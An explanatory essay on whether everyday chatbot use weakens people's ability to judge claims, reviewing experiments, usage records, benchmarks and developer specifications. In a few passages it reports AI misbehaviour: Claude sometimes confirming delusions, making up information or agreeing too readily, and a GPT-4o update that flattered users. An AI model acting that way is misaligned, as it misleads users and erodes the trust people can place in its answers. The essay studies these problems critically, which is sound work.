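Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and searched less actively when there was none. That habit would still harm patients, but a doctor could probably break it in days, while a lost skill might take months to rebuild. Retesting the same doctors after some weeks without AI would help to distinguish the two explanations.

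### Following wrong advice

Fact-checking experiments show how people can over-rely on AI when judging claims. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether they believed the headlines and others whether they would share them. Some participants also saw a fact-check from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13.

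In an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, AI fact-checks had no significant overall effect on discernment, measured as the percentage of true headlines people believed minus the percentage of false ones they believed. Discernment was 4.5 points lower with the fact-checks than without them (95% interval from 10 points lower to 1 point higher). It barely changed among people who could choose whether to see each fact-check. Others have nonetheless cited the experiment as evidence that imperfect AI fact-checks reduce discernment.

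The harm was clearer on the headlines the AI got wrong or could not judge. People were 12.8 points less likely to believe the four true headlines (of 20) that the AI had called false, and 9.1 points more likely to believe the two false headlines (of 20) it was unsure about. These six headlines would lower discernment by about 3.5 points, most of the estimated 4.5-point drop. People may have believed the two false headlines more because they had seen the AI reject many others and took its uncertainty as a sign that a headline might be true.

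Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's verdicts on true headlines were usually uncertain, so the human fact-checks were much more useful there, and the result doesn't show that people learn more from humans than from AI. ChatGPT 3.5 is also very old now, and a current model that searches the web would confirm many more true headlines. The experiment is still useful evidence of how people respond to AI mistakes, which are rarer now but may therefore be harder to notice.

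More recent experiments in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) measure the gains and losses from reliance more precisely. The researchers gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people either worked alone or could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest.

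People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was correct, 25 points higher, and 31.5% right when it was wrong, 14 points lower. They consulted the AI on only about half of the puzzles, but when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it four times out of five.

These figures also show why relying on an imperfect AI can still raise accuracy. If the AI is right on a share p of the puzzles and people go on using it in the same way, their accuracy will be

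71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

This equals the 45.8% they would score alone when p is about 0.36, so on these puzzles an AI that was wrong six times in ten would still have helped slightly on average. The threshold is so low partly because people often got the puzzles wrong anyway, and because many of them would have given the same wrong answers as the AI without it. The threshold would be higher on a topic people knew well, or if the AI made errors they would not have made themselves.

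The effect on confidence is harder to defend. People with access to the AI were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people without it, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher because the AI was wrong about half the time. People who saw more of the AI's errors were not significantly less confident. Most of them probably didn't realise they had seen any, because nobody told them whether their answers were right.

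In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These people rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. They had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. But they still followed most of the wrong advice. Because they got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

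None of this shows that people lost skill. Everyone in the second and third experiments attempted one puzzle without the AI, at a random point in the series. In the groups without time pressure or extra rewards, 47% and 42% got it right, close to the 46% among people in the first experiment who never had AI. With pay and feedback, the figure rose to 64%. Many people evidently had reasoning ability they weren't using, which may also explain the drop in persistence after AI help with fractions. The comparison with the first experiment is rough, because the participants came from different sources and some got the unaided puzzle before they had used the AI.

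The experiments suggest that skill protects people from overreliance. People with higher scores on a short intelligence test, and people who enjoy thinking hard, did better when the AI was wrong. People who trusted AI more did worse. If relying on a chatbot weakened people's skill at evaluating evidence, it could also make them less able to notice the chatbot's mistakes. Nobody has yet followed people for long enough to see whether this happens.

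### Political information from a chatbot

One study seems to have found both worrying outcomes, more confidence and less discernment. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala gave political news to 894 people in the United States and India. Each person got articles from either Google News or a search system based on GPT-4o, and either read them as a list or discussed them with a chatbot.

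Jaidka and colleagues later wrote, in summarising the result, that people who got political information from a chatbot were more confident but less discerning than people who got the same content as a list. The claim about confidence is well supported. Confidence was just under 0.2 standard deviations higher among people who used either chatbot than among people who read the Google News list.

The second part is doubtful. People who discussed the GPT-4o system's articles with a chatbot scored about 0.19 lower on discernment than people who read the Google News list, a barely significant difference. But people who read the GPT-4o system's articles as a list scored 0.15 lower, so conversation accounts for only about 0.05 of the fall, well within the margin of error. The chatbot that used Google News had no significant effect. If discernment did fall, the choice of articles may have mattered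 more than the conversation.

Even the direction of the result is somewhat unclear. One table in the supplement labels the outcome as susceptibility to misinformation and another labels it as discernment, which is the opposite. The negative scores fit the reported decline only if they measure discernment. If they do, the supplement shows the decline among men. But *The News with ChatGPT*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports in its abstract larger declines among people who were not men. The researchers may have changed their analysis between versions, but until someone explains these discrepancies, the study should count as weak evidence about discernment.

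Other trials of political information had better results. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had 2,858 British participants research issues such as immigration and vaccines using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both tools raised belief in true claims and lowered belief in false ones to about the same extent. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports a trial with California voters before the November 2024 referendums. People with a chatbot based on the official voter guide answered in-depth questions better than people with a digital version of the guide. The chatbot also reduced overconfidence.

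A chatbot doesn't always inflate confidence. In the three-country experiment with misleading photographs, it lowered confidence among Indian participants. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the purpose of the conversation matters more than its format, because the photograph chatbot confronted people with evidence against a claim, while the political news chatbot mainly summarised articles. Like most research on overreliance, these trials measured people's judgements during or soon after use, not how well they evaluated evidence later.

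### Losing a skill and never acquiring one

The pilots and doctors had trained for years before automation took over part of the work that kept them in practice. A few people are comparably skilled at evaluating evidence, including professional fact-checkers, scientists who review each other's papers and some journalists. If they let an AI do most of their checking, the research on automation is a reasonable guide to the risk. Casner's results suggest that they should worry more about their reasoning than about routine procedures.

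Most people have never had such training. Most of the Ugandan parents who had not heard the podcast failed a test of basic ideas about treatment claims. Someone who has never learned to ask who took part in a trial can't lose that habit by using a chatbot. The more likely harm is that they never acquire it, because the chatbot answers each question before they have a reason to learn.

Untrained people still have skills to lose. They tell true news from false fairly well on average, and they have habits such as asking who is making a claim and what that person stands to gain. A chatbot could weaken these skills if it became the only source people consulted. But people also use these skills with salespeople, politicians and relatives, so they get more practice than a pilot does at navigating without a map.

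Never acquiring a skill is a loss only if the person would otherwise have acquired it. That is unlikely for most adults but not for students, whose teachers set them work that requires practice. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The researchers also estimated lower results in later entrance exams. The students chose when to start using AI, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how their scores would otherwise have changed. The exams tested school subjects, not the evaluation of claims. Still, this study is a better parallel for most of the public than the colonoscopy study, because the students were still learning and may have missed practice they would otherwise have had.

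People entering expert professions face a similar risk. An experienced fact-checker who supervises an AI can draw on years of checking claims by hand, as Bainbridge's first monitors drew on their years of running plants, but a trainee who starts with the AI has no such experience. A newsroom could keep producing accurate fact-checks for years while fewer and fewer of its staff could recognise a subtle mistake. A study that looked for decline in individual fact-checkers would miss this, because the experienced ones might keep their skill while their replacements never reached the same level.

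Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Because nobody can simulate every fault in advance, the training should teach general strategies instead of set responses. Making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert would be a mistake, since they would stop trusting it. Trattner's simulations favoured changing the task instead, although the accuracy paradox might seem to recommend adding failures. Airlines can require pilots to spend time in a simulator, but only schools can require members of the public to practise evaluating evidence.

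## Surveys and records of everyday use

Nobody regularly tests how well the public evaluates evidence, so what we know about everyday use comes mainly from surveys and records of conversations with AI. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and these sources have an advantage over experiments because they cover large numbers of people asking their own questions. But none of the studies below tested the same people's unaided judgement before and after they used AI.

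### What workers say about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of tasks done with AI from 319 people who use it at work. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had made activities such as analysing or evaluating ideas take more or less effort. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more.

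In the Fortune article *AI might already be warping our brains*, Berger (2025) presented the survey as a warning that AI may leave our judgement "atrophied and unprepared". That phrase comes from the survey paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues paraphrase Bainbridge's argument about automation. It is not a finding of the survey, which did not test anyone's judgement.

People who put in less effort when using AI aren't necessarily losing skill. A task may take less effort because the AI has done part of it well, and people may trust the AI most on the tasks where it is most reliable. Lee and colleagues also point out that someone who uses an AI's text unedited may have read it carefully and found nothing to change. Microsoft Research, where several of the researchers work, says the survey suggests that people check AI output more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That is roughly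 what people should do if checking takes time.

Self-reports can also be wrong in either direction. Some participants in the MIT study said the chatbot had taught them something, although unaided accuracy had not improved. People who have stopped noticing an AI's mistakes can't report missing them.

### AI use and critical-thinking scores

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) found that among 666 participants, those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. They also offloaded more of their thinking, and Gerlich concludes that this partly explains their lower scores.

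We would expect this correlation if AI use weakened people's thinking, but also if people who find it hard to evaluate evidence turn to AI more often, as the woman with the sports drink did. Those people would also offload more, so the finding about offloading doesn't show which came first.

Age could produce the same pattern. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's score. Young people average 50 on a test and 80% of them use AI heavily, while older people average 60 and 20% of them use it heavily. If the two age groups are the same size, heavy users will average 52 and light users 58. These numbers are invented, but Gerlich found that younger participants depended more on AI and had lower scores. Researchers can adjust for age, but it is harder to adjust for everything else that might matter, such as how much people enjoy thinking hard.

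To learn more, researchers have to follow the same people over time. The study of Chinese secondary-school students described earlier was done this way, so it is more informative about harm, even though the students chose when to start using AI.

### What conversation records count

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot, over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, AI models labelled the conversations and the researchers saw only grouped results. They report that Claude actively taught in 67% of the roughly 175,000 conversations in which the user seemed to want to learn something, which is about 47% of all conversations.

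"Teaching" here describes Claude's style, not what anyone learned. If Claude explained why we can learn little about other people from a trial in athletes, the conversation would count as teaching even if the user skipped the explanation. Claude mixed several methods in 61% of the teaching conversations, mainly went step by step in 17%, and mainly explained in 13%. Examples, analogies and Socratic questions were the main method in less than 9% combined, so Claude seldom taught mainly by asking questions.

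The labels may be unreliable. For each one, Shao and colleagues revised their instructions to the AI until it labelled the same ten test conversations correctly, which doesn't show how accurately it labelled the rest.

Users did not seem passive. They used Claude's output unchanged in only 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those with high stakes. But a transcript doesn't record whether someone opened the original trial in another tab, and a conversation in which the user believes Claude's mistake may look like a success. Churina and colleagues rightly note that these records don't settle whether the teaching builds understanding or encourages offloading.

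In an earlier analysis by Anthropic (2025), the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task, a rough measure of offloading, rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Over the same period the models improved and Claude gained a broader range of users, so the rise may not mean that individuals became more dependent. Even if they did, they might still have been able to do the tasks themselves.

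### Conversations that may mislead

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. The potential to distort beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, for example. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms was more common in conversations on some topics, including health (about 5%) and relationships and lifestyle (about 8%).

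When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, which is the opposite of correcting them. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average. A company that judged its chatbot by such ratings could therefore make it worse for people's beliefs and judgment without noticing.

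Sharma and colleagues say that their measure concerns "outcomes, not capacities", so someone whom Claude misleads once may still be as good at evaluating evidence as before. In their view, losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Skill at evaluating evidence surely meets that test, unlike navigating by the stars, which satellite navigation has made unnecessary. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not see whether anyone's judgement got worse over several months.

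### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On the social network X, users can reply to a post and ask Grok, the site's chatbot, whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and a similar bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a share of 17.8% in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, found 21.7% in a later sample of 41,735. The three teams used different definitions and covered different languages, so the figures don't show a trend.

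Bobek and colleagues found that 77% of users had asked Grok something only once. They had only a sample of Grok's replies, so some of these people had probably asked more often. But if most people do ask so rarely, Grok can hardly do much to build or erode their skill.

Mei and colleagues found that people also used Grok to settle arguments or support their own side. Someone who only wants to win an argument has little reason to study the evidence.

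Grok often gives users little evidence to study. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests for fact-checks from January and February 2026. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence. A person who gets an answer without a source learns Grok's verdict but can't easily check it or see how to check the next post.

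When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the questioned posts to be true. That figure alone doesn't show whether people were good at picking out false posts, because that depends on how many of the posts they saw were true. If 80% were true, people questioned false posts at about four times the rate of true ones, which would show some discernment. If only half were true, they questioned both at about the same rate and did no better than chance. The records don't include the posts that people read and didn't question, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

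The 51% also depends on Grok's verdicts, which can be wrong. Wack and Warren report that in a newer version of Renault and colleagues' study, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on 58% of 188 posts. But the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 59% of the time, so many of the posts must have been hard to judge.

These answers can still correct people. *@Grok Is This True?* includes an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. The records on X don't show whether people then judge the next post better, because someone who stops asking Grok may have learned to judge posts without help or may have started believing whatever they read.

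### Tests of the assistants

Researchers have also tested whether AI models behave in ways that should help people learn. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, using 500 test messages per behaviour. An AI model wrote the messages, and another marked the replies.

In the test of encouraging learning, a typical message came from a student who wanted help understanding a problem without being told the answer. Each reply started with 10 points and lost 7 for giving the answer, 5 for offering a method that needed no thought from the student, and 4 for not asking guiding questions, among other deductions. The average score was 33.5%, the third lowest of the six tests. Models typically explained the steps and then gave the answer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 62%, and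 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 43%.

These scores partly show how well models follow instructions, because the students had asked them not to give the answer. Most people who ask whether a sports drink works make no such request, so models probably withhold the answer from them even less often. The marking scheme is also based on the assumption that giving the answer is bad for learning. That was true in several of the mathematics trials, but not for the novices who learned to diagnose cancer with an AI that in effect gave them the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials to test whether the behaviour they reward helps people learn.

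In the test of correcting misinformation, models received a paragraph full of information that contained one false statement and asked no question. The average score was low, at 39.6%, but still the second highest of the six. Most replies neither pointed out the error nor repeated it. The result is weak evidence of how well models answer when someone asks whether a claim is true. But it suggests that people can't count on a chatbot to correct a mistake they haven't asked about, so they still need to notice doubtful claims themselves.

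The newest of these models came out in 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. Sturgeon and colleagues found that more capable models were not consistently better at supporting agency, so we shouldn't assume that the newer ones do more to encourage learning.

More recent tests still found mistakes on new claims. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting claims to Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models just before publishing its own fact-checks of those claims. The models made multiple errors, such as accepting AI-generated political banners as real. When news is breaking, there may be no published fact-check for a chatbot to find, so people need their own judgement more.

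### Field data that would help

Staggered roll-outs would help show how everyday use of AI affects skill. An employer or school system could introduce an AI tool at half of its sites in January and at the rest in July, choosing the order at random. Everyone would take an unaided test with new claims before January and again in June. If both groups averaged 60% on the first test, and in June the sites with AI averaged 62% and the others 66%, neither group's average would have fallen, but the AI would have reduced its users' improvement by four points. Testing only in June would reveal the gap but not show that both groups had improved.

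People at the waiting sites could still use chatbots at home, which would make any effect look smaller. Chatbot companies could avoid much of this problem by randomly giving some users a version of their product that answers at once and others a version that asks for their judgement first, then inviting both groups to take an unaided test some weeks later. This would show which version is better for users' skill, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

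Such a study would have to be large, but not by the standards of these companies. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it would need about 880 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. If one user in ten agreed to take the test, the company would have to invite about 8,800 per group. Those who agreed might not be typical users, and some would use AI during the test, as many of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies did.

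X might already offer a rough natural experiment. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to only about 62% of posts that asked it for a response. Researchers could compare people who got an answer with people who didn't, to see which group later shared fewer false posts on other topics. This would also test whether people notice doubtful claims when nobody has asked them to. But X set stricter limits for users who didn't pay, and Grok may ignore some kinds of request, so the two groups might have differed from the start. A single answer would also probably have a tiny effect, so researchers would do better to study people who had asked Grok many times.

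## What serving a user's epistemic interests would require of an AI

Nobody yet knows how everyday AI use changes people's judgement, but companies have to decide what their chatbots should do when someone asks whether a claim is true. The woman with the sports drink has an interest in learning the truth about it, in trusting the chatbot only as much as it deserves, and in being able to judge the next claim herself. The reply that best serves one of these interests may not best serve the others.

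Suppose the chatbot is right about 95% of such claims and she would be right about 60% on her own. If she always accepts its answer, she will be right 95% of the time. If a warning about AI errors leads her to overrule it on a fifth of the claims, more or less at random, her accuracy falls to 88%, even though she is thinking for herself more often. Overruling the chatbot helps only where it is less likely to be right than she is, and she needs some skill to recognize those cases.

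### When it is reasonable to depend on someone else

In a 1985 essay, *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on experts. A patient can have good reason to think that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, even if she couldn't follow them. If that gives her no reason to believe the diagnosis, then most of what anyone believes is irrational, because nobody can check more than a tiny part of it. And if she worked out her own diagnosis instead, she would have worse grounds for it. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. Even scientists rely on each other in this way. He cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone.

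Whether this argument extends to chatbots depends on what reasons people have for trusting them. A patient knows that her doctor trained for years and holds a licence that can be taken away, whereas a chatbot has no licence. But researchers can test a chatbot on thousands of claims and count its mistakes, which nobody does with a family doctor. Those counts could justify relying on the chatbot, though only for the version tested and for similar claims, and only if users know about them.

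Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track record. Several of these work badly for judging chatbots. A fluent argument is a poor sign of accuracy, since people in the debunking experiments rated an AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than its arguments against one. Agreement between two chatbots is also weaker evidence than it seems if they learned from much the same text. Goldman made the same point about experts who merely follow one another.

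A track record is better evidence, but one person can hardly collect one. To rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the woman would have to check 59 of the chatbot's answers and find no mistakes. She would also need a way to check them. C. Thi Nguyen has pointed out that laypeople can easily test experts in some fields but not in others. If a mechanic repairs a car badly, the owner will soon find out, but someone who gets bad advice about a food supplement may never notice.

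Dependence can still be reasonable, but choosing the right source takes some skill. The woman has to notice when an answer cites no source, when experts disagree, and when a mistake would be serious enough to justify a second opinion, though she doesn't have to be able to analyse a trial. An AI that serves her interest in well-placed trust would make these things easy to see. If it also taught her to look for them, she could use the same skill with other chatbots, doctors and newspapers.

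### Being the source of one's own judgement

Some philosophers think that accuracy is not all that matters. Churina and colleagues draw on Catherine Elgin's account of epistemic agency, in which responsible judgement requires people to be the source of their own epistemic acts, not just recipients of correct conclusions. On their reading, a system that gives someone a verified answer replaces her agency instead of supporting it, even if the answer is accurate. An explanation doesn't solve the problem, because it comes with a conclusion that she did not reach herself.

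This standard, read strictly, conflicts with Hardwig's argument. A patient who accepts a diagnosis, or a physicist who accepts a colleague's measurement, would also fail it. Elgin's 2013 essay *Epistemic Agency* suggests a less demanding reading, since it describes thinkers as jointly responsible for the standards they use to accept beliefs. On this reading, the woman acts as an agent if she trusts the chatbot about drinks for reasons she could defend and would stop trusting it if those reasons failed. This less demanding standard is more plausible because people can meet it without becoming experts in everything they need to know.

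Giving users more agency does not necessarily make them more skilled. The exploratory version of Althea left more of the judgement to its users than the summary version did, but its users did no better on new claims ten days later. Someone who values agency for its own sake could still prefer the exploratory version, but not because it teaches more.

Having people verify an AI's answers doesn't necessarily make them feel more in charge. Trattner describes a preregistered experiment by Liao and Sundar with a misleading AI assistant. Some participants saw only a cue that they could verify its answers, some had to verify them, and some could choose to. The groups that had to verify or were given the choice trusted the assistant less, which was appropriate because it was misleading them. But the experiment found no difference in how much agency participants felt.

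Public policy has a related debate about whether to steer people's choices or improve their competence. A nudge, in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's sense, changes how a choice is presented so that people are more likely to choose well. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast this with a boost, which gives people a skill or rule they can use themselves. An intervention was probably a boost if people go on choosing better after it ends.

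By that test, the Ugandan school lessons were a boost, and a reminder to think about accuracy is a nudge. AI corrections have not yet passed the test for skill at evaluating evidence, even where the corrected belief lasts.

Supporters of boosting argue that it is harder to use against people because it needs their cooperation. It also leaves people with a skill they keep if a company changes its chatbot or starts selling advertisements in it. But boosts take effort, and Hertwig has suggested that nudges are likely to work better when people lack the motivation to learn. Boosting also risks putting the blame on the wrong party. If a drinks company cites a trial in athletes in an advertisement, stopping the advertisement would be more efficient than teaching everyone who sees it to read trials. However, regulators can't check every claim, and they have no power over what a friend recommends.

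### May an assistant withhold the answer?

An AI meant to boost people's skill might refuse to give a verdict until they have tried to reach their own. Whether that is paternalistic depends mostly on consent, since Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition of paternalism is interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, for her own good. A pupil working with a tutor has accepted, or her school has accepted for her, that the tutor will not do her homework. The woman with the sports drink asked a question without agreeing to any such arrangement, and a chatbot that replied "What do you think?" would be making her work for an answer it could have given at once.

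If withholding an answer is effective enough to teach the user something, it is also enough of an imposition to need a justification. She could ask another chatbot in ten seconds, but if that makes the interference trivial, it makes the lesson equally trivial.

A better defence appeals to what she would want on reflection. The chess students described earlier knew that too much help would stop them learning and asked for it anyway. Someone who knows this about herself might welcome a limit she sets in advance, as someone trying to eat less may keep biscuits out of the house. If a chatbot then declines to give the answer, it is enforcing her own decision. She may change her mind halfway through, and the chatbot can't tell whether she is being lazy or now needs the answer urgently, so a reasonable rule is to let her override the limit after a short delay.

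In any case, the chatbot must be open about what it is doing, because pretending not to know the answer would be a lie. It also should not withhold answers about an urgent danger. A parent who asks whether a child can safely take two medicines together needs the answer, and any lesson about evidence can come later.

Withholding a verdict isn't paternalistic when there is no settled verdict to give. If studies of a minimum wage conflict, a chatbot that describes the disagreement is reporting the evidence accurately.

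### What developers say their models should do

The two best-known statements of how a chatbot should behave both address dependence, and both try to avoid paternalism.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It tells Claude not to foster excessive reliance on itself if this isn't in the person's genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them.

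Anthropic's position on epistemic autonomy is close to Hardwig's. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic accepts that people can healthily depend on an AI for information, as they do on a doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the AI is reliable and their trust responds to whether it is. Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

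These principles don't settle what Claude should do about the sports drink. The woman hasn't said that she wants to learn, and she might endorse relying on a chatbot for such a small matter. But if she asks about health products every week, she might on reflection prefer to know what to look for. Anthropic suggests, mainly for risky requests, that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best policy for all of them. That exercise is useful here too. Most of them probably want a quick answer and a few would like a lesson, so the best policy may be to answer the question and offer the lesson.

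OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026. The new version is based on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to boosting.

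The Spec also limits how far GPT may go in pursuing that aim. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency and risks paternalism. GPT may point out overlooked consequences and "help the user reflect", but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. It would be doing so if it withheld an answer because it expected her to be grateful later.

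An AI may give hints instead of full answers if a developer asks it to. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from 2024, gives the example of a mathematics tutor whose developer has told it to do this. The model should keep giving hints even if a pupil asks for the solution, because the developer's instructions rank above the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this kind of ranking partly by appealing to human autonomy, arguing that people, rather than the model, should decide which instructions count. A school can therefore have a chatbot that makes pupils work problems out themselves, while an adult using ordinary ChatGPT should by default get an answer.

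OpenAI's position on correcting people has also changed. The 2024 version of its Model Spec included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which is hard to reconcile with correcting a false belief. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from OpenAI, describes a later version in which the model should "seek the truth together" with users and help them make their own best decisions, without steering them towards an agenda. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 version adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

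Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution's ideals, and according to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In the 2025 HumanAgencyBench tests, even the best model scored far below perfect for encouraging learning.

Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, objects that Anthropic says little about how it uses the constitution to train Claude. Shany also asks what happens if Claude's loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with its commitment to an environment of well-placed trust. Such a conflict could arise if a user asked whether she relies on Claude too much, since an honest "yes" might lose Anthropic a customer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. One such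 case is when a user wants a quick verdict this week but would also like better judgement next year.

A more basic problem is that neither company has committed to a measure. "Endorse on reflection" and "strengthening people's ability" are claims about users, so nobody can confirm them by reading the model's replies. To test them, a company could measure and report how well users judge new claims without help after some weeks of using its chatbot.

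### Study modes

Developers have also built separate modes for people who say they want to learn. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that July, and Google followed with Guided Learning in Gemini in August. All three use questions to lead the user through a problem in steps instead of giving the solution straight away. OpenAI's first version was an ordinary ChatGPT model with special instructions written with teachers' help. The company said it planned to train the behaviour into its models later.

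A study mode largely avoids the charge of paternalism because users turn it on themselves. But when OpenAI launched its version, students could switch back to ordinary ChatGPT at any point in a conversation, and the chess experiment suggests that many would do so when a problem got hard.

There is little evidence on whether these modes work, and less on whether they improve people's evaluation of claims. The closest trial was an exploratory one that Google and the education company Eedi ran in 2025 with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. It tested LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google trained for teaching. Pupils who made a mistake in mathematics chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor checked before sending. The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no editing. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM then solved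 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had worked with a human tutor alone.

This is encouraging because the problems were on a new topic, so the pupils may have learned something general. But the trial was small, a tutor was on hand to correct the AI, and the pupils were in lessons where a teacher expected them to keep going. By contrast, pupils who used the hint-giving tutor in Bastani's trial afterwards did no better than those who had used textbooks.

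### Training an AI to improve people's skill

A study mode that consists only of instructions may have to work against the model's training. Companies usually train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce replies with high predicted ratings. A person who rates a reply as soon as she has read it can judge whether it was clear and quick, but not whether it will help her evaluate a different claim next week.

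Liu and colleagues describe current assistants as short-term collaborators. An assistant will keep solving the same kind of problem for as long as a student asks, whereas a good mentor would stop after the third time and talk about learning to do it alone. Liu and colleagues argue that surface-level changes won't fix this.

Users can even give higher ratings to AI that serves their epistemic interests less well. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested designs that made people think before they accepted an AI's advice, for example by making them decide first. These designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would train it not to make people think first. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. The company later explained that training partly on users'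 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened other parts of the training that kept flattery in check.

An alternative is to reward the model for what people can do later. In its simplest form, the reward would be

reward = A + λS

where A is the accuracy of the person's belief about the claim she asked about, S is her later unaided discernment on new claims, and λ is how much the later skill counts. Training on A alone sets λ to zero. No experiment can find the right value of λ, because it depends on what the person wants. A medical student should probably have a chatbot with a high λ for medical claims and might reasonably want zero for claims about car insurance.

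Buçinca and other colleagues tried something similar in a 2024 paper, using offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from records of past decisions instead of experimenting on new people. The algorithm used records of how earlier participants had done with different kinds of AI help to work out which kind to give each person at each moment. The researchers rewarded one version when people made correct decisions with the AI, and another when people learned about the task. They then tested both on new participants, in experiments with 316 and 964 people. The version trained for accuracy reliably made people more accurate, but the one trained for learning improved learning only in some cases.

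One likely reason for the difference is that a correct decision immediately shows that the help worked. Learning appears later, after a person has received several kinds of help, so it is hard for the algorithm to identify which of them caused it.

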